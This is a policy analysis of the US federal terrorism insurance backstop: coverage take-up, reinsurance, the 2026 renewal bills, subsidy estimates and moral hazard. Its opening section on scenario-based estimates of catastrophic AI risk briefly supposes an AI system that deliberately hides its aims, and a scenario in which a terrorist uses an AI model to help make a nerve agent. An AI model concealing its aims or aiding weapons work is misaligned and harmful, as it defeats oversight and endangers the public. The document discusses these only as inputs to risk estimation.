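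Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have been described but have not happened, and those that nobody has yet imagined. The September 11 attacks belong to the first group and the Atlanta bomb to the second. Given unlimited time, every possible catastrophe would occur and enter the loss record. Writing scenarios is a way to learn about some of them sooner. It also counters what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

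They describe losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z of random size. If N catastrophes occur in a period, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

If there are λ attacks per year on average and the average loss per attack is ξ, the expected annual loss is λξ. A radiological bomb attack that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $10 billion has an expected annual loss of $50 million. The variance of the annual loss is λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of a single loss. Even if every such attack cost exactly $10 billion, the standard deviation of the annual loss would be about $707 million, or about fourteen times the expected loss.

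The process-knowable risk estimate adds up λξ for every catastrophe that people have observed or imagined. It gets its name from leaving out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. For observed catastrophes, λ is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and ξ is their average cost. For imagined ones, underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, read the scenario and estimate both numbers.

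Suppose three attacks in the past 30 years cost an average of $1 billion each, so the observed risk is $100 million a year. Adding the radiological bomb raises the estimate to $150 million. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and picks up only a fraction π of the imagined risk from casual reading. If π is 0.3, the analyst's estimate is $115 million, which is $35 million too low. In general, the shortfall for each imagined catastrophe is (1 − π)λξ.

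### What the estimator assumes

That result depends on the underwriters being right on average, because the shortfall measures the analyst's figure against the estimator rather than the true risk. Suppose the radiological bomb's true frequency is once in 2,000 years, a tenth of what the underwriters estimated. The true total is then $105 million a year. The analyst who mostly ignored the scenario is off by $10 million, and the one who trusted the underwriters is off by $45 million.

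Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses come with "no reality check". They add a random error to each estimated loss and assume that these errors cancel out, so the total is less precise but still correct on average. They also consider the risk that anxious underwriters exaggerate a scenario so much that a regulator bans or delays an AI system without good reason. They find this more likely in the early rounds, when a single inflated estimate carries more weight.

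Their main protection against exaggeration is to have one group write the scenarios and a separate group estimate the odds. A writer tries to make a catastrophe vivid and detailed, and vivid stories can seem more likely than they are. An independent underwriter can read the same story and give it a probability close to zero. In their model, this separation improves the estimate if underwriters make smaller errors about frequency as the imagined catastrophe gets larger. That condition is hard to meet because underwriters usually know least about the largest catastrophes.

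Another assumption is that catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, so that one event doesn't change the likelihood of the next. This fits terrorism poorly because security tightens after a successful attack, as in Woo's model. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the assumption may suit an AI system that deliberately hides its aims, because such a system would avoid revealing when it was likely to act. But an AI catastrophe would presumably also lead governments and companies to change their precautions.

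Adding detail to a scenario makes its loss easier to calculate, because insurers can look up which buildings they cover, but it also complicates estimating the probability. The chance of a bomb at one Atlanta street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. An insurer needs the chance of any radiological bomb in any city, so somebody has to decide how many similar attacks the Atlanta scenario represents and make sure no other scenario counts them too. Carpenter and colleagues note that analysts can add up only categories that do not overlap, and they leave open how much detail a scenario needs.

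Scenarios can be useful even when they produce poor estimates, because they help people find ways to prevent or limit a disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The authorities could interrupt the plot at several points, for instance by monitoring what people ask the model or by watching the laboratories the plotter would need. On this view, a government should keep commissioning scenarios as long as the better estimates and prevention ideas from the next one are likely to be worth more than it costs to write and underwrite.

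### A data call for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government run such an exercise for catastrophic AI risk. They wrote after the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, alarmed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had called in leading banks to discuss it. The exercise would provide information, and the government could run it without also promising to share insurers' losses.

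The paper argues that existing war games about AI produce stories but no systematic estimates of the damage, while insurers have the staff, computers and habits needed to produce them. The government can also make insurers take part. By the paper's reading of official estimates, more than 700 insurers answered the data call in 2017, whereas the insurance market Lloyd's of London relied on 57 firms for its disaster scenarios in 2023. Repeating the exercise would build expertise in both government and industry. It would also be cheap, since running the whole terrorism program costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. That excludes the insurers' time, but 90 hours a year is a small burden for a large company.

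The main weakness of the proposal is that the Treasury doesn't ask insurers how likely its scenarios are. It even tells them to assume that the Secretary quickly certifies the Ashburn attack. If such an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected insured loss is about $146 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about $1.5 million a year. The insurers' answers don't help to choose between these figures, because they estimate the size of the loss (ξ in *Dark Speculation*) but not the frequency of attacks (λ).

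This also undermines Carpenter and colleagues' reply to the common objection that official disaster stories would spread panic about AI and hold back useful technology. They argue that the discipline of underwriting would lead underwriters to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but underwriters could do this only if they estimated probabilities. An AI data call would need to add a question about probability, and ten years of terrorism scenarios provide no evidence of how well insurers would answer it.

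An insurer can use an estimate of the loss alone to decide how much capital to hold and to limit how many of its customers depend on one cloud provider, much as it already limits how much it covers on one city block. But, as with a probable maximum loss, it also needs some view of frequency to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

Scale is another difficulty. The attacks in the Treasury's scenarios happen in one place and end within days, while an AI catastrophe might spread around the world or set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues accept this concern but give three reasons to experiment anyway. First, insurers already study pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters that AI might cause, so estimates for one disaster could be reused for another. Second, nobody can tell which scenarios are workable without trying them. Third, almost any policy for AI will have to operate on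 a large scale.

The Ashburn scenario gives some support for extending the method, since nearly nine-tenths of its insured loss comes from a nationwide outage rather than the explosion. However, that outage affects one provider, lasts a week and follows a timetable the Treasury set. If the disaster itself changed how quickly services recovered or which systems failed next, insurers could not work out their losses by looking up their policies.

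Carpenter and colleagues cite terrorism insurance as evidence that an apparently hopeless risk can become insurable. Terrorism looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and a thriving industry now insures it. But that market had been working for more than a decade before the first data call, with the federal government promising to share the largest losses, so its growth is better evidence that the guarantee works than that the scenarios do.

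Nobody has been able to check the estimates against a real certified attack. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the estimates are more reliable because nearly the whole market contributes answers. They also say the Treasury compares its catastrophe estimates with similar ones from the states, but the Federal Insurance Office describes comparing only premiums with state data. They present the $240 billion nuclear loss as an example of insurers' estimates from the data call, though the Treasury produced that figure by running commercial models itself.

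Collecting more answers doesn't improve accuracy the way collecting more independent guesses might. Each insurer estimates only its own loss, so more answers make the total more complete but don't provide a check on the other estimates. The Federal Insurance Office says that many insurers also use the same few commercial models to prepare their answers. An error in one of those models would affect all of its users in the same direction.

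Liability may be the hardest part of AI risk to estimate with invented scenarios. Much of the insured cost of an AI catastrophe could come from lawsuits against the companies that built or used the system, and the Treasury usually leaves lawsuits out of its scenarios because insurers can't predict them well. Liability estimates can be far off even after an event. In 2002, the Joint Economic Committee expected liability to make up 34 percent of the insured loss from the September 11 attacks, but a later industry estimate, cited by the Federal Insurance Office, was 12 percent.

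The Treasury could test insurers' estimates without waiting for an attack. It changes the scenario every year, so nobody can tell whether insurers would give similar answers to the same question twice. It could repeat the Atlanta scenario to check whether the estimates are consistent, though this wouldn't show whether they are accurate. It could check accuracy by asking insurers to estimate the cost of a real cloud outage before they add up the claims, then comparing the estimates with the total.

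## Did coverage return, and has private capital replaced the government?

Congress created the program in 2002 to keep terrorism insurance available and affordable, and to give private insurers time to build enough capacity to cover terrorism by themselves. Most businesses now have some terrorism cover, although the exact share depends on how it is measured. Private insurers and reinsurers also carry much more of the risk than they did in 2003, but they have gone without the federal guarantee for only 12 days since the program began.

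### How many businesses have terrorism cover?

In 2003, the program's first full year, 27 percent of commercial policies included terrorism cover. By 2006 about 60 percent did, according to earlier Treasury studies that the Federal Insurance Office cites. Over the same years, Congress made the program less generous by raising the deductible from 7 percent to 17.5 percent. Falling prices probably explain more of the increase in coverage than the program's terms do.

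The office now measures take-up in several ways, with very different results. The table covers US insurers but leaves out workers' compensation, which always includes terrorism coverage, and captives, whose owners are in effect deciding whether to insure themselves.

| Share with terrorism cover | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of policies | about 80% | 79% | 76% |
| By premium | 63% | 59% | 56% |
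| By property policy limits | 75% | 47% | 41% |
| By liability policy limits | 68% | 60% | 77% |

The measures differ because large and small customers make different choices. Suppose an insurer has ten customers. Nine are shops, each insured for $1 million at a premium of $5,000, and all accept terrorism cover. The tenth is an office tower insured for $91 million at a premium of $135,000, and its owner declines. The take-up rate is then 90 percent by number of policies, 25 percent by premium and 9 percent by policy limits.

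Take-up of terrorism cover measured by property limits has fallen by almost half since 2018, while take-up measured by number of policies has barely changed, so owners of large properties probably account for most of the decline. The number of policies shows how common the cover is among businesses, most of which are small, but limits are a better indication of how much of the damage from an attack insurers would pay for.

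The figures for limits are also the least steady. Take-up measured by liability limits jumped from 62 to 88 percent in the West between 2024 and 2025, and there is no obvious reason why so many businesses there would suddenly want the cover. A few very large policies, or a change in how some insurers report them, could produce that jump. Take-up measured by premiums is steadier and shows a moderate decline of seven percentage points in seven years.

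### Why has take-up fallen?

The office suggests that the decline could reflect changes in the wider property insurance market, or buyers' decisions that its data cannot explain. Its state figures offer some support for the first explanation. In 2025, Florida and Hawaii had the lowest take-up by premium, at 40 percent, followed by Louisiana at 43 percent. All three are exposed to hurricanes, which make property insurance expensive. New York's rate was 58 percent, lower than Nebraska's 63 percent, so fear of an attack does not explain the pattern.

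In Illinois, 73 percent of property premium came from policies with terrorism cover, compared with 58 percent of liability premium. In Florida the order was reversed, with 29 percent for property and 51 percent for liability. Hurricanes raise the price of property cover much more than that of liability cover. An owner whose property premium has doubled may look for something to cut. Terrorism cover is one of the few parts of the policy the owner can decline, and its price will usually have doubled too.

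Another explanation, from a Treasury advisory committee, is that customers may have moved to other types of insurer instead of giving up the cover. This cannot explain the whole decline. The office's separate figures for 26 metropolitan areas include captives and foreign specialists, and take-up by property limits there still fell from 58 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. Elsewhere in the country it fell from 61 to 52 percent. Some owners may have bought separate policies outside the program, which the take-up rates do not count.

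Take-up rates also leave out businesses that insurers turned away because the insurers already covered too much property nearby. The office relies partly on package policies, which small and medium-sized businesses usually buy. Policies with terrorism cover account for about 78 percent of package premiums. This is good evidence that insurers make the offer the law requires, but weaker evidence about whether landmark towers, which had the most trouble getting cover in 2002, can now get it.

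Workers' compensation needs a different test because every policy must cover terrorism. If insurers found the risk intolerable, they would refuse customers, who would then have to use the residual market, a last resort where states assign customers to insurers at higher prices. The residual market's share of premium stayed between 4 and 6 percent from 2007 to 2024, and the share of businesses insuring themselves rose only from 23.9 percent in 2007 to 26.1 percent in 2022. Employers have therefore had little trouble finding coverage while the program has existed.

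### What would have happened without the program?

Nearly everyone who sent comments to the Federal Insurance Office in 2026 credited the program with keeping the market stable. The insurance broker Aon credited it with raising take-up by roughly 130 percent, about the size of the increase since 2003. But the program already existed in 2003, and insurers' capital was recovering over the same period, so the increase does not measure the program's contribution.

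Most of the commenters also benefit from the guarantee. Insurers receive it without paying in advance, brokers earn money arranging the cover, and lenders and property owners want cheap protection for their buildings. The state regulators' association has less to gain financially, but it too believes private insurers would not consistently provide "meaningful capacity" without the program. The Congressional Research Service is unsure whether cover would remain available and affordable if the program expired, but it expects at least some instability.

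The program's lapse in January 2015 is the only direct test of how the market works without it, but a poor one. Twelve days was too short for insurers to set new prices, for reinsurers to offer new contracts or for lenders to decide which loans to stop making. Anyone who expected Congress to act soon also had good reason to wait. Some businesses did lose cover they had been paying for when insurers' exclusions took effect. The office reports that the market fluctuated when the program lapsed and when its renewal was in doubt, but gives no figures for the size of the disruption.

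Insurers' preparations for later deadlines are more informative. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents policyholders, told the office that when Congress has left renewal to the program's final year, its members have received policies with "springing exclusions," which cancel the terrorism cover if the program ends while the policy is in force. A one-year policy that starts in February 2027, for example, runs a month past the program's expiry at the end of that year. A trade association for insurers warned that its members would begin excluding terrorism from such policies.

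This exclusion is stronger evidence than an insurer's warning to Congress, because an insurer that writes it into a contract risks losing the customer to a competitor. That risk is small, however, if everyone expects the program to be renewed. The exclusion shows that insurers do not want to keep the same cover at the same price without federal help, but not what they would offer at a higher price or with a lower limit.

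Some insurers sell terrorism cover without federal help. In 2025, businesses bought 3,865 standalone terrorism policies that did not qualify for the program. These policies brought in $212 million, about a quarter of all standalone terrorism premiums. Among larger US insurers, the share of standalone premiums from non-qualifying policies rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2025.

These sales show that a private market can exist, but their premiums equal less than 5 percent of what insurers and captives collect for terrorism cover under the program. Insurers also do not have to offer these policies to everyone, so they can choose customers who do not add to an existing concentration of risk. If the program ended, far more businesses would want such policies, many of them in the same few city centers.

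### How investors reacted to the Act

Economists have looked for the program's effects in share prices as well. Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, studied 13 events on the way to the Act's passage. An event study of this kind compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that the rest of the market would predict:

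abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. Researchers estimate α and β from the share's behavior at other times. Suppose a builder's shares normally move one for one with the market, so that α is 0 and β is 1. If the market rises 1 percent on the day a bill advances and the builder's shares fall 0.5 percent, the abnormal return is −1.5 percent. Investors apparently thought the news was bad for the builder.

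If the lack of terrorism insurance was doing serious damage to construction and lending, shares in those industries should have risen as the Act became more likely. Brown and colleagues found that share prices mostly reacted negatively in the industries the Act seemed most likely to affect: banking, construction, insurance, real estate investment trusts, transportation and utilities. For property and casualty insurers, the Act was at best neutral, because it took away their option not to offer terrorism cover.

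They suggested several reasons investors in the other industries might have been disappointed. The Act may have blocked more efficient private solutions, and it did little about nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. It may also have led investors to expect less federal aid after an attack, since the government could say that businesses had been able to buy insurance.

The result weakens the claim that the Act rescued the economy, but share prices are a noisy measure of a law's effects. Congress debated the bills in public for over a year, so investors had often anticipated the news, and other news affected the same industries on the same days. Share prices also reflect the expected profits of listed companies, while much of the benefit could have gone to private developers, tenants and construction workers. Finally, investors in 2002 were guessing at the effects of a three-year program,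 without knowing that it would last for decades.

The program probably made terrorism cover cheaper and easier to find, especially for large buildings in city centers, and ending it suddenly would disrupt contracts that depend on it. Nobody has shown how much construction or employment it has added.

### How much do private reinsurers cover?

Private reinsurance is the best measure of the shift to private capital that Congress wanted, because reinsurers were the first to stop covering terrorism in 2001. Treasury studies estimated their capacity for US terrorism risk at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005, $6 billion to $8 billion in 2006, and no higher in 2014.

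The data calls produced much larger figures. For 2023, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of reinsurance that would respond to a terrorist attack, and captives reported another $41.7 billion. Part of the increase is probably real, since brokers and reinsurers also describe a greater willingness to cover conventional attacks. But the older figures are estimates of how much reinsurance reinsurers were willing to provide, while the newer ones are the combined limits of every insurer's contracts.

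Those limits could never all pay out after one attack, because no attack would cause large enough losses at every insurer. The $76.6 billion total therefore overstates the available money. About 74 percent of it, or $57 billion, applied to insurers' co-payments, but the whole industry's co-payments cannot exceed $20 billion in a year, which is 20 percent of the $100 billion program cap.

The remaining $20 billion or so applied to losses within insurers' deductibles, which totaled roughly $50 billion at the time, so insurers would have to pay most of their deductibles from their own money. By 2025 the share of reinsurance that applied to deductibles had risen from 26 to 31 percent. Including captives, the share was only 20 percent in 2025, because captives buy a lot of reinsurance but have very small deductibles.

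Every type of insurer except captives buys less reinsurance for terrorism than for natural catastrophes, and the office finds that terrorism reinsurance is growing more slowly. Many reinsurers include conventional terrorism in contracts that mainly cover storms and earthquakes. Insurers can easily get some protection this way, but these contracts often exclude particular locations or nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks.

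Reinsurers' capital worldwide grew by nearly 85 percent between 2014 and 2025, to about $805 billion, so a general shortage of capital does not explain the gap. Investors have preferred risks they can estimate more easily, as they did in 2002, when new reinsurers raised billions of dollars and mostly avoided terrorism.

Buyers of catastrophe bonds show the same preference. They earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds and similar arrangements provide about $118 billion of reinsurance. The office knows of only two terrorism programs among them, both for government-backed schemes abroad. Britain's terrorism reinsurer has raised £100 million this way and France's €100 million, each less than 5 percent of the private protection the scheme buys.

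### Has the transition happened?

Insurers and policyholders, rather than the government, would now bear the cost of small and medium-sized attacks, mainly because Congress raised the deductible and let it grow with premiums. Insurers kept selling the cover as their share increased, and the office saw no disruption when Congress last reduced the federal share, between 2015 and 2020. Warnings that the market could not bear any more risk therefore deserve some skepticism.

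The same record cannot show that insurers could manage without a guarantee. An insurer can accept a larger deductible because it knows roughly how bad its worst case is, and without the federal share above the deductible, its losses would no longer have that limit. The Reinsurance Association of America told the office that reinsurers commit as much capital as they do because they assume the program will continue. If so, private reinsurance has grown partly because of the guarantee, and the added capital may not be available to replace it.

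In 2015 Congress created a committee of industry representatives to advise the Treasury on private ways of sharing terrorism risk. In June 2026 the Treasury was still reviewing applications to join the committee, and two proposed research centers that would help insurers estimate terrorism and cyber risks were still being planned. Reinsurers told the office that terrorism models had improved in recent years, but without any "transformational changes." Insurers still largely lack information about how often attacks will occur, which was the second obstacle in 2001.

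### Why Congress keeps renewing a temporary program

Congress limited the program to three years to give the market time to recover. Insurers have since rebuilt their capital, but they still have almost no loss data, so each time the program was due to expire, its supporters have been able to argue that the original problem still exists.

The politics also favor renewal. The program has paid no claims, so its opponents have no expensive bailout to cite. Its beneficiaries are well organized. When the House voted in June 2026, groups representing mortgage lenders, real estate agents, building owners, insurers and reinsurers sent letters of support, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The people who would pay surcharges after an attack do not yet know they would, so they have little reason to lobby.

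The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's 2026 bill would increase both federal spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The estimate accounts for the chance of attacks and for the surcharges that would follow them. An extension can appear to save money because the Treasury must collect 140 percent of whatever it has to recover. This also makes renewal easier to support, since members of Congress don't have to find money for it elsewhere in the budget.

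The expiry date also creates pressure to renew the program. As it approaches, insurers add springing exclusions and developers worry about their loans, and supporters can cite both as proof that the market still needs help. Some of this disruption comes from uncertainty about whether Congress will act, and it might fade if the program ended on a date that everyone believed was final. Congress has never tried that and has instead bargained over the terms, which allowed members worried about taxpayers to vote for the 2005 and 2015 renewals in return for a smaller federal share.

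By 2026, few lawmakers still described the program as temporary. French Hill, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, told the House that terrorism was a permanent part of American life. Emanuel Cleaver, a Democrat who helped lead the debate, argued that the private market would not provide enough terrorism insurance on its own. Neither offered a plan to end the federal guarantee.

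### The 2026 bills

The House and Senate agreed on a seven-year extension but disagreed about whether to change how the Treasury certifies an attack. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 on June 29. The Senate's version, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), changed only the expiry date and the deadlines for collecting surcharges.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
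|---|---|---|
| Program expires | End of 2034 | End of 2034 |
| Loss an attack must exceed for certification | $5 million, then $10 million from 2029 | $5 million |
| Deadline for certification | 90 days after public notice of a review, or up to a year after the damage if information is lacking | None |
| Explanation if the Treasury reviews an attack but does not certify it | Required in its reports to Congress | Not required |
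| Deductible, federal share, trigger and cap | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The House committee's earlier version of the bill had not allowed a review to last more than 90 days. The option of a longer review answered the objection that investigators might need more time. Mike Flood, the bill's sponsor, argued that a deadline would reduce uncertainty for insurers and their customers. Cleaver also wanted to prevent officials from using the program capriciously, and compared the danger to reports that a federal employee had withheld disaster aid because of political yard signs.

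The deadline in the House bill would have started only after the Treasury announced a review. The bill allowed the Treasury to announce that it was not reviewing an attack but did not require it to, so the Secretary could still have said nothing about an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing.

Lloyd's and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the House bill but would have preferred an extension with no other changes. Hemenway reported that the Senate passed such an extension by unanimous consent on September 28, after its banking committee approved it 24 to 0. The House then dropped its own version and passed the Senate's on December 8. The vote was 379 to 23, according to LegiList's bill-tracking page, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026).

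*7-Year Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that the bill was awaiting President Trump's signature on December 9. If it becomes law, the Treasury will have until September 30, 2031 to collect mandatory surcharges for attacks before 2030, which is two years later than the current deadline for an attack in 2026. For attacks from 2031 onward, the deadline will be September 30, 2036. An attack in the program's last month would again leave the Treasury about 21 months to recover its money.

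## Is the federal guarantee a subsidy, and does it encourage risk-taking?

Insurers, including captives, collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023, according to Treasury figures that Webel cites. They paid the Treasury nothing for its share of the risk. Critics call this free reinsurance and worry that it encourages businesses to concentrate in dangerous places. Supporters answer that the Treasury has paid nothing either, and that after an attack it would recover most of what it paid out.

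### The value of a promise that never pays

A guarantee has value even before an attack happens, just as fire insurance is worth paying for in a year without a fire. Suppose the government promises to pay $10 billion after an attack that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The expected cost is $100 million a year. The chance of going 23 years without a payment is still about four in five, so a long quiet period doesn't show that the promise was worthless. A private reinsurer would charge more than $100 million a year, because it would have to keep capital available. Anyone who gets the promise free saves that charge every year.

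If the government expects to recoup all its payments, the guarantee is closer to a line of credit. The GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017) therefore counts the program as a subsidy only to the extent that people expect the government not to recover its payments. It puts the subsidy at zero with full recovery and at up to $1.6 billion a year with none.

The GAO based the higher figure on what private reinsurers charged other countries' terrorism schemes, which was about 2.5 percent a year of the amount the reinsurers promised to pay. It applied that rate to the roughly $65 billion that the US government might owe after a $100 billion attack. The resulting figure is a rough guide, because the GAO assumed the government would buy more than 30 times as much reinsurance as Australia's scheme, which bought just under $2 billion in 2014.

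The government also bears a risk even if it eventually gets its money back, since it would have to pay when an attack had probably weakened the economy. The Congressional Budget Office's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk* explains that an apparent budget saving from federal loans or loan guarantees can become a cost once the estimate includes what investors would charge to bear this kind of risk.

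The requirement to collect 140 percent of the mandatory amount offsets some of this, but businesses can deduct the surcharges from their taxable income. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a $140 surcharge reduces tax revenue by about $29. That leaves the Treasury about $111 for every $100 it has to recover, and the extra $11 has to cover interest as well as risk.

### Who gains, and who pays?

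Insurers receive the guarantee but probably keep only part of its value. Free reinsurance lowers every insurer's costs, so competition pushes down the price of terrorism cover. Insurers' share prices reacted little to the Act, which is consistent with this. The GAO concluded that policyholders would be the main recipients of any subsidy, and CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* (2015) notes that many policyholders are large businesses.

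The gain is greatest for the buildings that would otherwise cost the most to insure, but it may not all go to their owners. In the CBO paper *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks*, Torregrosa (2007) describes the program as shifting part of the burden from commercial property owners and their tenants to taxpayers. Many commercial leases pass insurance costs on to tenants, so those tenants benefit first when premiums fall. When the lease ends, a landlord with a scarce city-center site can raise the rent by part of the tenant's savings. Over time, much of the gain probably goes to whoever owned such sites when Congress passed the Act, since later buyers would have paid more for them. Tenants should keep more of the gain where developers can easily add offices.

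Companies that own captive insurers benefit more directly. Torregrosa reports that the original Act encouraged companies to set up captives, because a captive could pass most of its parent's terrorism losses to taxpayers and other policyholders after a small deductible. Those losses could include nuclear or chemical damage that other insurers would not cover. Congress added a program trigger in 2005 partly in response, but the trigger gives no protection once losses from an attack exceed it. In the Treasury's Atlanta and Newark scenarios, captives would still receive nearly all the federal money.

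The surcharges would fall on a much larger group, including low-risk businesses and those that had declined terrorism cover. The GAO called this a cross-subsidy to the businesses that bought the cover, but did not estimate its size.

Charging only those businesses would be difficult, though it might seem fairer. After the $20 billion attack in the earlier example, the surcharges would equal 3.4 percent of one year's eligible premium but roughly two to three years of all terrorism premiums. Businesses could avoid the charge by dropping their terrorism cover, which would defeat the purpose of the program.

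Torregrosa also reports an argument for spreading the cost widely. Terrorists attack particular buildings to harm the whole country, so everyone should help pay, as they do for national defense. That is a good argument for general taxes, but a weaker one for a surcharge on a warehouse's insurance.

Congress has raised the industry retention amount, so an attack would now have to be larger before taxpayers bore a permanent cost. If the Treasury collects the surcharges, most of the remaining subsidy goes from low-risk businesses to high-risk ones.

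### From an expected cost to an expected saving

CBO's estimates average over many possible outcomes, including the likely one in which no attack happens. The table shows its estimates for three extensions, in billions of dollars. The last row covers the first ten years of a 2014 bill whose main terms Congress enacted in January 2015.

| Extension | Federal spending | Revenue from surcharges | Net effect |
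|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, to 2007 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Costs 0.5 |
| Seven years, to 2014 | 7.7 | About 6.7 | Costs about 1 |
| Six years, to 2020 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Saves 0.45 |

The expected cost became an expected saving partly because Congress raised the amount the Treasury must recover. CBO also lowered its estimate of losses from attacks, as some commercial modelers had done. CBO's estimates draw on models that are weak at predicting how often attacks will occur. Torregrosa wrote that CBO had "no basis for estimating the probability" of attacks in any single year, so its figures are averages over assumed probabilities.

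The saving also depends on the surcharge rules. CBO calculated that if the 2014 bill had required the Treasury to recover 100 percent of the mandatory amount instead of 140 percent, the bill would have had a net cost of about $900 million. Giving the Treasury ten years after each attack to collect would have added about $1 billion to the bill's cost within the ten-year budget period but left the cost over all years roughly the same.

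In *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, Beider and Torregrosa (2020) expected the program to save money, but warned of a possible net cost if policy changed after an attack and the government did not collect the surcharges as the law requires.

CBO's averages leave out what a private investor would charge for bearing the risk. Its figures for the 2014 bill imply federal spending of about $550 million a year before surcharges. GAO's estimate of $1.6 billion, also before surcharges, is about three times as high. Much of the difference is probably the cost of capital, so the subsidy will look much larger to someone who thinks the government should charge a market price than to someone who wants it only to break even on average.

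### Charging in advance

Torregrosa calculated that premiums of about $850 million a year would have covered the government's average payments in 2006 and 2007. Dividing that sum among insurers is harder. Premiums based on each property's risk would give owners a reason to reduce that risk, but the government might not be able to get the information needed to set them. A fixed percentage of the ordinary premium would be simple but would do little to encourage owners of likely targets to protect them.

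The government could also auction its reinsurance, which would reveal how much insurers thought it was worth. Auctions take time and money to set up, so Torregrosa thought they would suit a long-term program. CBO later suggested that the government could buy private reinsurance for part of its exposure and use the price to guide what it charged for the rest.

An advance charge could replace the surcharges or, as the GAO notes, pay only for the government's promise and leave the surcharges in place. The GAO modeled charges that would raise enough for a $65 billion payment every 20, 50 or 100 years. Before expenses, these come to $3.25 billion, $1.3 billion and $650 million a year. The choice among them depends on how often attacks will happen, which nobody knows.

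Opponents of a charge argue that it would lead many businesses to drop their terrorism cover. Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, estimated that large US companies would buy only about 2.4 percent less terrorism cover if its price rose by 10 percent. The GAO cites a range of 3 to 7 percent from the version published in 2015.

These figures suggest that a modest charge would not make most buyers drop their cover. However, the 2010 estimate measures how much cover companies bought if they bought any, so it is weaker evidence of how many would stop buying altogether. Its sample also contained no small businesses.

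The effect of a charge would also depend on who paid it. A charge of $1.6 billion equals about 0.5 percent of eligible premium in 2025, but about half of what insurers and captives have collected for terrorism cover in an average year. Spreading it over all commercial policies would be less disruptive but would preserve the cross-subsidy.

### Do insurers diversify less?

The federal share could cause moral hazard among insurers by making it cheaper for them to concentrate their risks. Suppose the earlier insurer, with $1 billion of eligible premium and a $200 million deductible, already covers enough property on one block for a bomb there to exceed the deductible. If it insures another $100 million tower on that block, its own possible loss rises by $20 million and the government's by $80 million. A private reinsurer might also take most of the added risk, but it would charge more as the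 block filled up, while the government charges nothing however much the insurer adds.

Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, looked for this effect by comparing terrorism cover in the United States with ordinary US property cover, which has no federal guarantee. They found that insurers were much less diversified in terrorism cover, and interpreted this as "tentative evidence for moral hazard".

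Their 2010 paper with Kunreuther describes a test of this kind in detail. It started with 1,808 large companies that had arranged property insurance through the broker Marsh in 2007. Of these, 1,064 had terrorism cover, and the researchers could match 421 companies with complete data to their insurers, of which there were 15. They then estimated how insurers set prices:

ln(premium ÷ limit) = γ₀ + γ₁S + other factors

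S is the policy's limit divided by the insurer's total premiums or, for terrorism insurance, by its premiums in the lines the program covers. The other factors include the size of the policy, the insurer's finances, and the customer's industry and region. An insurer that worries about depending too heavily on one customer should charge more per dollar of cover as S rises, which would make γ₁ positive.

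γ₁ was positive and statistically significant at the 10 percent level or better for property cover, and negative and not significant for terrorism cover. Insurers apparently charged extra for concentration when they bore the whole risk, but not when the government shared it.

Another explanation, from Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, is that insurers have less freedom to choose a diversified group because the Act requires them to offer terrorism cover to every commercial property customer. That could explain why insurers' terrorism business is concentrated, but it is a less convincing reason for not charging more, because the Act sets no maximum price.

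The test has other weaknesses. S measures how large a customer is relative to the insurer's business, but terrorism losses depend on how close insured buildings are to one another. The data did not give the buildings' locations, so the researchers used the location of the Marsh office that arranged each policy. All the policies came from one broker in one year. Also, when one result is statistically significant and another is not, the difference between them may not be significant.

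The study also had no terrorism policies without the federal share to compare against. Terrorism cover cost these companies an average of 59 cents per $1,000, compared with $4.85 for property cover. Insurers may have added a standard percentage for a small risk they could not estimate, and might have done so even without a guarantee.

The GAO found that insurers ignore the federal share of possible losses when they set prices and limit how much coverage they provide in a small area. This is consistent with moral hazard, because an insurer can be careful with its own money while ignoring losses the government would pay.

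How careful an insurer needs to be depends on its deductible. Torregrosa cites a 2005 study in which 232 of 451 commercial insurers had deductibles above 15 percent of their net worth, while rating agencies become concerned about losses above roughly 10 percent of net worth. Those insurers had good reason to limit their exposure to a large attack even with federal help. A captive that insures a $500 million building with a $1 million deductible has much less reason to do so, so moral hazard is probably strongest among captives.

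### Do property owners protect less?

Moral hazard among property owners would affect where they build and how much they spend on security. Suppose barriers around a tower would cost $200,000 a year and reduce the expected annual loss from attacks by $300,000. If the insurer bore the whole loss, it could offer a discount large enough to pay for the barriers. If it bore only 20 percent, the barriers would save it $60,000, so it could not afford such a discount. The owner might then decide against the barriers, even though they would prevent more damage than they cost.

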